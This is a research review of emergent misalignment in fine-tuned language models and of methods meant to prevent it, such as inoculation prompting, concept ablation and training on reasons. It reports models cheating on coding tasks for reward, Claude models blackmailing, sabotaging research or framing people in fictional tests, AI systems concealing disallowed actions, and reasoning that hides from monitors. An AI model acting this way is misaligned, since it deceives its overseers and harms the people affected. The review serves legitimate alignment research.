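In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they averaged the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned responses to 50 prompts to get a direction associated with misalignment. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activations moved along that direction.

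Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If the rankings of the 368 heads were unrelated across copies, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001. All the top heads were in the six layers just before the point of measurement, but counting only the 96 heads in those layers raises the expected number to just 0.014. The copies therefore seem to use some of the same components, as one might expect of models that began with identical weights.

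Haseeb and Tahir next replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model while it wrote its answers. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

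The answers remained as coherent as before. Swapping the three shared heads' outputs between copies also restored most of those heads' effect on the models' preference for misaligned responses. This is causal evidence about the mechanism, but each rate comes from 144 answers to nine prompts. For the medical copy, the advantage over random heads could be as small as 1.7 percentage points, and more than a fifth of the answers were still misaligned, so other components contribute. The experiment locates a mechanism after training, so it doesn't test whether a different training choice would have prevented it.

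*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. In its experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately and prevent it from returning, but much of this effect depended on the length of the training responses. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They also found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. These findings don't directly contradict those of Haseeb and Tahir, because two models can share heads at the end of fine-tuning even if no internal measurement reliably predicts when misalignment will begin. But the results do make it risky to infer a lasting change of mechanism from a quick change in behaviour.

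### Keeping an unwanted lesson from spreading

The KL penalty needs examples from outside the training subject. Two other methods try to limit what a model learns without such examples. One of them, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and developers then use the model without that instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the method with training responses that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with "You always speak in Spanish" in every prompt learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the sentence was removed.

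Their explanation is that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising. The model already gives Spanish a high probability in that context, so a general shift toward Spanish would barely reduce the loss. Nothing in the prompt accounts for the capitals, so learning to use them generally still reduces it. The method also reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, which fits Betley and colleagues' finding about the security class. In both cases, the context gives an innocent or limited reason for the bad response.

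In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tried inoculation on a more realistic problem. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. Telling the models in a single line that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, although they still cheated more than 99% of the time.

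The models do the same thing in training but generalize differently. This difference in behaviour doesn't show whether they learned a different mechanism or learned the same one and tied it to the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring out the trait in inoculated models, which fits the second possibility.

Concept ablation fine-tuning acts on the model's internals. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They first look for directions in the activations that represent an unwanted concept, using principal components or sparse autoencoders, and pick out the relevant ones by examining the text that activates them. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions from the activations. If u is such a direction, with length 1, an activation x becomes

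x − (x·u)·u.

For example, removing the direction u = (0, 1) from x = (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). Because the concept can't affect the output during training, gradient descent has to fit the data some other way. The researchers stop removing the directions once training ends, so the finished model runs normally.

The method cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten in models trained to write insecure code, while the models still learned the coding task from unchanged data. Unlike gradient routing, which controls where in a network learning takes place, this method controls which concepts are available during training. The intervention blocks one route to a low loss, so the improvement plausibly comes from the model learning a different mechanism. But the main measurement is of behaviour, and the model might still represent the same concept along a direction that wasn't removed. The method also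 requires researchers to recognise the harmful concept in advance, which would be harder for scheming than for open hostility.

### Intervening during pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a lot of text about AI, much of it fiction about machines that turn on people. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. This reduced misaligned choices on their test questions from 45% to 9%, measured before post-training.

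Part of the advantage remained after post-training, as high path dependence predicts, but the post-training may have been too short to erase it. The experiment changed both the training documents and their timing, so isolating the effect of timing would require training two models on the same documents at different stages. Tice and colleagues measured answers to questions, so they can't tell whether the documents changed how a model makes decisions or what it predicts an AI would reply.

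Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar effect in models from the AI company Anthropic. They further trained the base model of a Claude assistant on synthetic documents. Some discussed Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave and why, and others were stories about AI systems that act admirably. Training on a large set of both reduced the resulting assistant's blackmail rate in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

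Their explanation is that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the effect of the safety training depended partly on the name.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefit would last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning on harmlessness. All four improved, and the three trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout.

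### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues' most informative comparisons concern what an example of good behaviour should contain. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three fictional situations in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of conversations:

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned actions in the tests |
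|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also reasons about its values | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | Not given | 19% |

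The responses in the second and third rows both show the right action, so the large difference between the rows comes from the rest of the response. The number of examples doesn't explain it, because the results were similar when each set had exactly 8,000 conversations. The last two rows use the same method to produce questions and again differ mainly in the quality of the answers.

The advice data were also much less like the test. In the advice data, a user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, whereas in the test the model itself had to act. Training on advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test. It also gave the best result for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often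 than later models in situations very different from those.

A training response can also have more effect if the prompt encourages the opposite behaviour. Among other instructions, Kutasov and colleagues tried telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Placing this instruction before well-behaved training responses reduced misalignment further. This is inoculation prompting in reverse. The instruction makes the good behaviour surprising, so the model learns more from it.

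All of this evidence is behavioural. The researchers propose that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning, and after training the model wrote out its options and rejected blackmail as contrary to its values. But the training data contained such reasoning, so the model could have learned to write it without relying on it. The models' answers also matched the constitution to different degrees depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, which suggests that they had not fully internalised it. This gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a complete mechanistic explanation for several of their results.

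Anthropic has tested a related approach, Model Spec Midtraining (2026), in which a model first learns the document that describes its intended behaviour. The aim is to improve how later alignment training generalizes.

### How far the benefits carry over

AI agents can now search for such training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten measurable problems, including deception and excessive flattery, and let them propose training methods and data. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The checks are broader than a single test score, but they still measure behaviour. The approach also applies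 only to failures that a benchmark can already detect, which excludes scheming, because a schemer would pass the benchmark.

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not the result of a controlled experiment, but it draws on a later period, in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal disallowed actions.

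The two Anthropic accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method, training on situations like the test, improved the test score without a comparable improvement elsewhere. Their successes came from particular kinds of data, on Claude models now several generations old, and they warned that the methods might work less well on more capable models. Training on reasons could therefore generalize better than training on bare demonstrations, even if much alignment training generalizes badly.

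Judging the result by behaviour is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks to detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

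Kutasov and colleagues' models would be good for testing whether the choice of training data changes how a language model arrives at good behaviour. The model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like situations and the one trained on 3 million tokens of advice both misbehave in about 1% of the original tests, but they differ on the broader audit. If researchers found a component that only the advice-trained model relies on, and disabling it brought back the misbehaviour, that would be evidence that the data had changed the mechanism. They would still need several training runs of each kind to show that the data, not the random seed, caused the difference.
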